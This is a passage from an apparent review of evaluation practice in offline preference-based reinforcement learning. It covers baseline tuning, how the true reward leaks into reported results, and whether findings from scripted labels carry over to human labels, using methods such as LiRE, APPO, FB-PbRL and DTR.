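Results above the reference may also be due to noise. Kang and Oh report that APPO outperformed the true reward on the same task, but its 63 per cent has a spread of 18 points over five runs, and the 7-point difference is less than one standard error. LiRE's results with few labels are also unclear. Choi and colleagues state that 100 labels were enough to beat the true reward on this task, yet one of their tables lists LiRE at 53 per cent with 200 labels.

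### Training length and baseline tuning

Choi and colleagues' main results come from reward models that passed through their labels 300 times. In an appendix they increased this to 5,000. These are the success rates with 500 labels:

| Method and formula | Passes | box-close | button-press-topdown | button-press-topdown-wall | lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, exponential | 300 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 51 |
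| Plain, exponential | 5,000 | 32 | 33 | 25 | 76 |
| LiRE, exponential | 300 | 23 | 13 | 1 | 58 |
| LiRE, exponential | 5,000 | 83 | 68 | 37 | 79 |
| LiRE, linear | 300 | 52 | 67 | 79 | 96 |
| LiRE, linear | 5,000 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 83 |

On box-close, longer training raises the exponential version of LiRE from 23 to 83 per cent, above the linear version's 77. Over all eight tasks, the linear version's lead over the exponential one shrinks from 29 points to about 6. The remaining lead is uncertain because the table lists the same average and spread, 77.27 ± 13.52, for the linear version on both button-pressing tasks, which may be a copying error.

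Longer training does not always help. On lever-pull, increasing training to 5,000 passes lowers the linear version from 96 to 83 per cent and cuts LiRE's lead over the plain model from 45 points to 7. Lists would have seemed a modest improvement on that task if tested only at 5,000 passes.

Equal numbers of passes also don't mean equal amounts of training. Kang and Oh, who followed Choi and colleagues' code, list a batch size of 512. At that size, 500 labelled pairs fit in one batch, so the plain model gets 300 updates in 300 passes. LiRE derives about 5,700 pairs from the same number of answers, so if it uses the same batch size, it gets about 3,600 updates. The plain model gets a similar number only in the 5,000-pass runs. There it averages 57 per cent over the eight tasks with the exponential formula, against 46 per cent for LiRE after 300 passes. The plain model's poor results in the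 main table are therefore at least partly due to too little training, although lists still give better results when both models train for 5,000 passes.

Giving rival methods the same linear formula narrows other gaps. On box-close with 500 labels, it raised OPRL from 5 to 47 per cent, close to LiRE's 52, though with the very large spread mentioned above. On dial-turn, it raised the plain model from 50 to 77 per cent, two points below LiRE. The formula did not help Preference Transformer or DPPO.

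Even a nominally identical baseline can give different results. Kang and Oh reran the plain model on Choi and colleagues' data with 1,000 labels:

| Task | Plain, Choi and colleagues | Plain, Kang and Oh | APPO | LiRE | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 17 | 27 | 34 | 89 | 93 |
| sweep | 91 | 88 | 17 | 76 | 98 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 1 | 0 | 63 | 81 | 56 |
| lever-pull | 51 | 89 | 77 | 99 | 98 |
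| Average of all eight | 44 | 51 | 56 | 83 | 86 |

On lever-pull, the rerun came out 38 points higher. Preference Transformer's 73 per cent is above the plain model's result in one paper and below it in the other. The spread between runs is too small to explain this. A difference in the code could be responsible, as could a lucky or unlucky draw of pairs if each team drew only one set. Choi and colleagues also report conflicting results for OPRL on the same task. With 500 labels and the exponential formula, it succeeds 55 per cent of the time in the main comparison and 96 per cent of the time in an appendix. The higher figure would put it level with LiRE.

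The problem also occurs with human labels. When Hejna and Sadigh retuned a baseline for their paper on Inverse Preference Learning, its score on hopper-medium-replay with human labels rose from 12 to 70. Most new methods improve on their competitors by less than that. Researchers should therefore report how many settings they tried for each method, and rerun baselines instead of copying published scores.

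### How the hidden reward leaks into results

A method leaks the hidden reward when its designers use true scores to make a choice that a real user would have to make without them. The learner can benefit from that choice even if it is never given the true rewards.

The most direct leak comes from choosing which policy to report. Researchers test a policy repeatedly during training, and can report the best result, the last one, or an average of the last few. Each of Kang and Oh's runs has 50 tests. If all 50 policies were equally good and each test had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best result would be about 9 points too high on average, because the expected maximum of 50 such errors is 2.25 standard deviations. The average of the last five would be unbiased, and its error would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points.

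In practice, successive policies differ in quality and their results are correlated, so the effect may be smaller. Tu and colleagues report that, across nine D4RL datasets, the last policy trained with their method, DTR, averages 82.9 and the best averages 85.1. On hopper-medium the difference is 3.8 points. Their main results use the last policy, and DTR leads the next-best method by 4.6 points. Reporting DTR's best policy instead would have increased that lead by about half.

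Choi and colleagues, like Kang and Oh, average the performance of the last five policies, which can make a method look worse than its best policy. Choi and colleagues note that LiRE's best policy on sweep was competitive, although LiRE's average was well below the plain model's. But a user without the true reward could not have identified that best policy, so the average is the right figure to report.

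Choosing hyperparameters can leak information from the true scores in the same way. Tu and colleagues adjust the maximum weight of one part of DTR's loss for each task, from 0.001 for opening a door to 3 for one of the Hopper datasets. They also vary the number of past steps the policy reads, and they chose both settings after comparing true scores. Yang and colleagues use one weight for their preference loss on all tasks. This leaks less, but they still chose the weight because it gave the strongest and most stable results. Kang and Oh also fix APPO's main setting across tasks.

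Researchers can decide when to stop training without consulting the true rewards. Tu and colleagues stop training their reward model once it agrees with 96.8 per cent of its training labels, a rule that a user with human labels could also follow. Held-out labels would be a safer guide, provided they count towards the labelling budget. For settings that researchers cannot choose using labels, they can tune on a few tasks, fix the values, and report results only on the other tasks.

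### APPO, FB-PbRL and DTR

Three recent methods show how far current comparisons meet the protocol:

| | APPO | FB-PbRL | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Automated judge | Automated judge in the main tests | Crowd workers |
| Behaviour data | Choi and colleagues' robot-arm data | Exploration data for the Control Suite | D4RL |
| Labels per run | 500 and 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Source of rivals' scores | Plain model rerun, the rest copied | Rivals run on the same data, some with their own choice of pairs | Partly copied from several papers |
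| True-reward run | With IQL only | Without fine-tuning for the task | With the same method |
| Floor | Wrong rewards, with IQL only | Preference loss turned off, on two tasks | None |
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |

**APPO** treats learning as a game between the policy and a pessimistic opponent. It trains a value function Q, the estimated long-term value of each action, by minimising

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left|\Delta_Q(A,B) - \Delta_{\hat R}(A,B)\right|$$

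The first term lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. In the second term, Δ_R̂ is the difference in return between two segments predicted by the reward model, and Δ_Q is the difference implied by the value function. This term keeps the opponent from departing too far from what the labels support. The policy is then optimised to choose actions that have a high value despite this pessimism.

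Kang and Oh describe APPO's performance as comparable to the state of the art because it had the best average rank of five methods, 2.1 against 2.3 for the plain model. With 1,000 labels, its average success rate is 56 per cent against 51. Their table leaves out LiRE, whose published average on the same tasks with the same budget is 83 per cent. This is partly justified because LiRE chooses its own pairs and APPO can use any reward model, including LiRE's. Running APPO with LiRE's reward model would be the natural experiment. The existing results show that APPO greatly improves performance on some tasks but greatly reduces it on sweep, and the average rank doesn't show how large these effects are.

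**FB-PbRL**, Yang and colleagues' method, first learns from unlabelled recordings which states tend to follow which actions. It summarises each state as a vector b of a few hundred numbers or fewer and represents a task as another vector, z. The labels then serve to find a z that points towards the preferred segments:

$$L(z) = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot b^+)}{\exp(z \cdot b^+) + \exp(z \cdot b^-)}$$

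Here b⁺ and b⁻ are the average vectors of the preferred and rejected segments. Yang and colleagues' derivation starts from a reward that is linear in b, so the search amounts to fitting a very simple reward model, although they say it removes the need for one. A second stage fine-tunes the vectors and the policy for the task.

These are average returns over four tasks per domain. The middle column is a version of the method that uses the same pre-training with an ordinary reward model:

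| Domain | Best earlier method | Pre-training with a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 714 | 847 |
| Maze | 338 (OPRL) | Not reported | 571 |

Pre-training accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain on Cheetah, two thirds on Walker and 38 per cent on Quadruped. The new way of using preferences contributes the rest. Some of the printed averages should be treated with caution because FB-PbRL's Walker average is 763 in the main results but 795 in the comparison with the reward-model version.

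The earlier methods rank very differently here than on the robot-arm data. LiRE comes last of five on Walker and trails OPRL by about 250 points on Quadruped. CLARIFY, a 2025 method that uses learned embeddings of trajectories to pick informative pairs, finishes slightly behind OPRL in all four domains. On Walker, all five earlier methods fall within 22 points of each other, even though they use labels in different ways. This suggests that their policy learners could not learn much from exploration data, whatever the reward. Training IQL on the same data with the true reward would test this, and would show whether the comparison is any evidence of how well the methods learn from preferences.

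Yang and colleagues compare FB-PbRL with methods that receive true rewards for 10,000 steps. They limit FB-PbRL's 2,000 pairs to 10,000 steps as well, to match the scale of supervision. FB-PbRL averages 826 on Quadruped, against 619 for the best of the other methods, but 501 in the maze, where the best of the others reaches 671. The comparison favours FB-PbRL in one respect, because it fine-tunes for each task while the others only infer the task from the rewards. However, FB-PbRL does use its labels efficiently, since cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered its return on Quadruped by only about 10 per cent.

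**DTR** addresses a weakness of offline algorithms that join parts of different recordings. If the reward model overrates one step, the algorithm may build a path through it that no recording contains. In Tu and colleagues' small example, raising the estimated reward of one step from 2 to 3 makes such a path look better than the best recorded one. DTR starts by imitating whole recorded trajectories with a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from the return still to be earned, and then gradually gives more weight to estimated action values. It also normalises the predictions of three reward models before averaging them.

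DTR averaged 82.9 on the D4RL locomotion data, against 73.3 for IQL with a preference-trained reward. DTR's labels come from people, so its result does not belong in a ranking of methods on automated labels. Other methods can also get part of this gain by adding DTR's normalisation, which raised the average of TD3+BC, another offline algorithm, from 51.9 to 64.1, but raised IQL's by only about 1 point. The walker2d-medium-expert dataset does little to distinguish the methods, since seven of the eight score between 108.0 and 109.7, and IQL scored 106.2 there even with zero rewards.

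## Whether results carry over to human labels

Researchers who use automatic labels hope their results will also hold with human labels. This could mean that the two kinds of label agree on most pairs, that policies trained on either kind perform about equally well, or that the same method performs best with both.

Results can carry over to human labels in some respects and not others. If people disagree with the labelling program only on pairs of trajectories with nearly equal returns, a fifth of the labels can differ with little effect on the policy. If human labels lower every method's score by 20 points, the ranking of methods stays the same. Someone who uses a benchmark to choose a method mainly needs the ranking to hold.

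### Do people and programs prefer the same segments?

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human labels with labels computed from returns. They used a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, an agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 labelled pairs of segments in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. They could prefer either segment, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements. The program that produced the automatic labels preferred the segment with the higher return and would have declared a tie only if the returns were exactly equal.

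The first round used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks, because the agents had not yet received any information about the tasks. After the researchers removed 27 pairs that people could not judge, the crowd's labels matched the program's 71 per cent of the time for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. Some of the disagreement came from the crowd's ties, which always counted as mismatches because the program never assigned ties. A program with a tie threshold would probably have matched the crowd more often.

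People also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely, rose from only about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A majority vote of 50 people is therefore a much steadier label than one person's, but the offline studies discussed below used a handful of annotators at most.

Kim and colleagues found a more systematic difference when they tested Preference Transformer on domains including AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In one pair, the program's label favoured the segment in which the robot was closer to the goal, but the human annotator preferred the other because the robot in the first had flipped onto its back. In another pair, the annotator noticed which way the robot was heading, which the program's label did not reflect. The researchers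 chart the disagreement rates and describe them as "quite high" for every task.

They also describe the AntMaze reward as zero everywhere except near the goal. Summing only this reward would leave most pairs tied, so the program in their example must have accounted for distance some other way. Anyone who repeats the comparison should state which reward the program uses.

The human labels in this study came from the researchers themselves, who followed written rules. In AntMaze, they marked down a robot that was falling, hovering or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other one. For the two-legged walker, they marked down slipping and walking on one leg. The program and the researchers therefore used different definitions of good behaviour, which explains some of the disagreement between their labels. Adding penalties for falling and moving the wrong way to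 the reward used for automatic labelling would probably bring the labels closer together.

One person can estimate how often human labels agree with return-based labels by labelling 300 pairs, which takes 15 to 25 minutes at three to five seconds a comparison. If agreement is around 75 per cent, its standard error is about 2.5 points. The disagreements are worth sorting by the difference in return between the two segments. If they fall mostly on close pairs, a simulated judge with a tie threshold or random errors can imitate them. If people often reject a segment with a much higher return, the reward function probably leaves out something they care about.

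### Do the policies perform equally well?

Metcalf and colleagues compared each policy's return with that of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. These are averages over ten seeds, with human labels first and automated labels second:

| Period | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
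| Up to the last round (steps 0 to 190,000) | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round (steps 190,000 to 500,000) | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first row comes from a separate experiment in which both reward models learned from the same pairs and the agents then trained for 20,000 steps. Human labels gave better policies, which the researchers attribute to ties. Early behaviour is mostly aimless, and the crowd often called two segments equal when the program always labelled one as better. If the researchers are right, the advantage comes partly from the program's settings, and a tie threshold could have reduced it. The advantage is also short-lived, since the average scores up to the last round differ by no more than 0.02.

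After the last round, policies trained on automated labels did better than those trained on human labels, especially on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. A reward model trained on human labels would then generalise poorly to later, better behaviour.

Some of their other results fit this explanation badly. Annotators agreed with one another more as training went on, and by the later rounds they agreed most on standing, the task with the largest performance gap. Over the whole of training, standing was also the task on which their labels matched the program's least. The annotators may have shared a standard for good standing that differed from the one the program used.

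The scores can't establish whether results carry over to human labels, because they are calculated with the same reward function as the automatic labels. A policy that did exactly what the annotators wanted would still lose points wherever their standard differed from the reward. The learned behaviour also wasn't always what the researchers had asked for. One agent trained on human labels to walk learned to run, with both feet off the ground at times.

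Discarding the pairs that people disagreed on did not consistently help. After the first round, the researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. On walking, the random set scored 0.87, the high-agreement set 0.56 and the low-agreement set 0.49. The random set also did best on standing, but the high-agreement set was slightly ahead on running. These results give dataset builders who collect several votes per pair a reason to be wary of keeping only the unanimous pairs.

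All of these agents learned by acting, which limits what the study can show about offline datasets. After the first round, agents trained on the two kinds of label behaved differently, so later scores reflect both the labels and that behaviour. The large final gap also opened after labelling had stopped, when the agents kept changing but the reward models did not. That mismatch is less of a risk offline, where the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour. The first-round experiment is closer to the offline case because both judges labelled the same recordings, but its scores cover only the start of training, when even an agent with the true reward had made little progress on running.

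Kim and colleagues compared human and automated labels offline by training three kinds of reward model on each, then training policies with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). "Plain" is the ordinary step-by-step model, "LSTM" is a recurrent network that uses information from earlier steps, and "PT" is Preference Transformer. The AntMaze and locomotion figures are average D4RL scores, and the robot arm figures are success rates in per cent. All are averages over eight runs per task.

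| Domain | Labels | Plain | LSTM | PT | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Automated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | Automated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Automated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer's averages are similar with human and scripted labels, while the other two models do worse with human labels in every domain. The plain model's largest drop is 17 points, on locomotion. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

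Most of that drop comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where the plain model scored 63 with automated labels and 12 with human ones. Hejna and Sadigh later raised the score with human labels to 70 by retuning the model. With that score, the plain model's locomotion average with human labels would be 77, less than 3 points below its average with automated labels, so the apparent effect of human labels was largely due to poor tuning.

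Similar averages can also hide large differences. In the larger AntMaze layout, human labels raised Preference Transformer's score from 23 to 42 on one dataset and lowered it from 45 to 20 on another, and these changes nearly cancel out in the average.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, point out that a simulator bug also affects the AntMaze scores. In the recordings, the goal changes from episode to episode, but the bug makes the simulator test every policy on one fixed goal. When they corrected the simulator, IQL's scores with the true reward fell from 55–66 to 1–15. They left AntMaze out of their comparison for this reason.

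Their experiments also give a sense of how large a difference must be to be meaningful. They trained Preference Transformer on the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published for hopper-medium-replay and scored 60. Kim and colleagues had scored 85 with the same method and labels, and 94 with automated labels. The two teams' results on human labels therefore differed by 25 points, more than the difference between human and automated labels in the original results.

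Shin and colleagues found similar performance with human and automated labels in a six-person pilot study of a maze navigation task. They pooled the participants' labels and used ensemble disagreement to select 15. The policy trained on these had a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for one trained on the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 100, this is 87. The same selection method scored 86 with 15 automated labels.

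Reaching a marked point is an unusually clear task, so people had little reason to disagree with the scripted labels. Results can differ more on a walking task. On walker2d-medium-expert, the 2026 method based on video and optimal transport scored about 17 points lower with human labels than with scripted ones.

### Does the best method stay the best?

To find out whether a ranking of methods carries over, researchers have to train several methods on both automatic and human labels. Metcalf and colleagues used only one method, so they couldn't test this, although their study is the most detailed on the other two points.

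In the table above, the models rank in the same order with human and automated labels on AntMaze and the robot arm. On locomotion, the LSTM model comes first with automated labels and Preference Transformer with human ones. This reversal depends entirely on hopper-medium-expert, where the LSTM model scored 86 and Preference Transformer 39 with automated labels, compared with 39 and 69 with human labels. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer comes first, the LSTM model second and the plain model third with either kind of label.

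Hopper-medium-expert is a poor dataset for testing whether results carry over to human labels. Even with the true reward, the score had a standard deviation of 41 points over the eight runs, and Li and colleagues found that IQL does well there even with the reward reversed. Tuning could change the ranking just as much. If the plain model had the higher score that Hejna and Sadigh obtained on hopper-medium-replay, it would move from third to second with human labels.

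An and colleagues compared their method, DPPO, with two versions of Preference Transformer, one that trains its policy with IQL and one that uses Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). DPPO learns to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then moves the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred segment, without fitting a reward model. With human labels on six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2.

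When the researchers switched from human to automated labels, DPPO and the IQL version performed much as before, but the CQL version did far worse. They take this as further evidence that human and automated labels are not interchangeable. The ranking stayed the same because the CQL version had already come last with human labels on the locomotion, pen-turning and kitchen tasks. Testing with only automated labels would have identified the same best method but exaggerated its lead over the CQL version.

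The fall is also opposite to the one Kim and colleagues saw in their plain model, which did worse with human labels. Automated labels are therefore not simply easier than human ones, and researchers can't correct a score obtained with them by subtracting a fixed amount.

DPPO came first in this comparison, which used human labels, but last on the robot-arm replay data of Choi and colleagues, who used automated labels. The tasks, recordings and number of labels also differed, so the two results are weak evidence about the effect of the labels.

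Choi and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels for LiRE, their method based on ranked lists. One of the researchers gave 200 labels for each of three methods on a new dataset for the button-press-topdown task. The table sets the success rates, in per cent, beside those with 500 automated labels on the original dataset:

| Formula and labels | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
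| Linear, 200 human labels | 43 | 74 | 91 |
| Linear, 500 automated labels | 37 | 55 | 67 |
| Exponential, 200 human labels | 38 | 41 | 78 |
| Exponential, 500 automated labels | 10 | 20 | 13 |

With the linear formula, which LiRE normally uses, the ranking is the same on automated and human labels. With the exponential formula, SeqRank is ahead of LiRE on automated labels but far behind on human ones. The automated result may be due to too little training, since longer training greatly raised LiRE's score with this formula.

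The higher scores in the human rows don't show that human labels are better, because those rows used different recordings. The ranking of the methods is also less certain than the large gaps make it look. The researcher labelled only one set of pairs for each method, so repeated training runs can't show whether one set was unusually helpful. It would also have been hard to hide the method from the annotator, because LiRE compares each new segment with several others in a row. An annotator who knows the method can recognise this pattern and might unintentionally label more carefully.

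The pilot study by Shin and colleagues allows a comparison of ways to choose pairs. Besides an ensemble, they tried dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running one network many times with different parts switched off. On the same scale as before, the scores in the maze were:

| How the pairs were chosen | Automated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72 | 87 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 86 | 87 |
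| Ensemble information gain | 71 | 65 |
| Dropout disagreement | 53 | 68 |
| Dropout information gain | 44 | 69 |

Ensemble disagreement has the highest score in both columns, but with human labels its lead over random selection disappears. The human labellers may not be the cause, since the human-labelled pool had only 600 pairs to choose from and the lead with automated labels was already fragile.

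None of these comparisons clearly shows human labels changing which method is best, but they are too small to rule that out. Most involve three methods and a few annotators, often the researchers themselves, and the reward hardly matters on some of the datasets.

A stronger test would start with recordings that have passed the check with wrong rewards. People outside the research team would label the same pairs as the program, and every method would train separately on each set of labels, with equal tuning. Methods that choose their own pairs, such as LiRE, would each need a separate session of human labelling, preferably with several annotators. Repeating the test with several sets of pairs would show whether the ranking of methods changes more between human and program labels than from one set of pairs to another.

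### Designing the interface to fit the model

Researchers can try to bring people's answers closer to what the learning method assumes, instead of making the program more like people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game in which a car loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

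Suppose two segments start five moves from the goal. In the first, the car drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the second, it drives three moves towards the goal. Their returns are −1 and −3, so a judge comparing returns prefers the first. If the coins are not worth the detour, the best possible total from the start is 45. The car can still reach that total after the second segment, but it can reach at most 41 after the first. The first segment therefore has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0, so a judge comparing regret prefers the second.

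The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one criterion or the other:

| Change | What people experienced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | The screen showed the return or regret of each segment | Answers closely followed either criterion |
| Training | They learned to apply one criterion before labelling | Answers closely followed either criterion |
| Wording | Only the question changed | Answers moved towards either criterion, but significantly only for some criteria and settings |

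Showing people the return or regret requires the reward function, so it serves only as a proof of concept. Training people or rewording the question could work in a real project. In a follow-up, however, people trained on a criterion in one domain had to apply it in another, and for one of the criteria their answers no longer conformed to it. The researchers suspect that the procedure was too tiring.

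This training may change what the labels measure. A person who has learned to add up coins and moves may stop marking down a reckless route, because recklessness isn't part of the total. The labels would then fit the model better but reflect less of what the person cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they want to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. They could hold that function fixed in the game, but in a task where it is unknown, nobody could check directly whether the training had changed people's goals.

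Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that any way of asking is neutral. It cites studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement. On this view, collecting preferences is like designing a survey, where the wording always has some influence. For example, the written rules that Kim and colleagues followed told the annotators how to weigh a fall against distance travelled. The objection therefore applies to some extent to every human dataset, which is a good reason to publish the instructions with the labels.

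For someone relying on automated labels, results from training annotators matter more than results from showing them extra information. An annotator who sees two returns on the screen and picks the larger is applying the same rule as the labelling program, so their agreement with it is no evidence about unaided judgement. But if a project plans to train its annotators to judge by return, a benchmark labelled by return becomes a better guide to the labels they will produce.

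The project can then test for the harm the objection predicts by asking people without the annotator training to compare the finished policies. Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison, where evaluators watched pairs of trajectories without knowing which reward model had trained each agent. The evaluators preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer, but they were again the researchers. Outside evaluators could use the same method, without a reward function, to judge policies learned from the labels of trained and untrained annotators.
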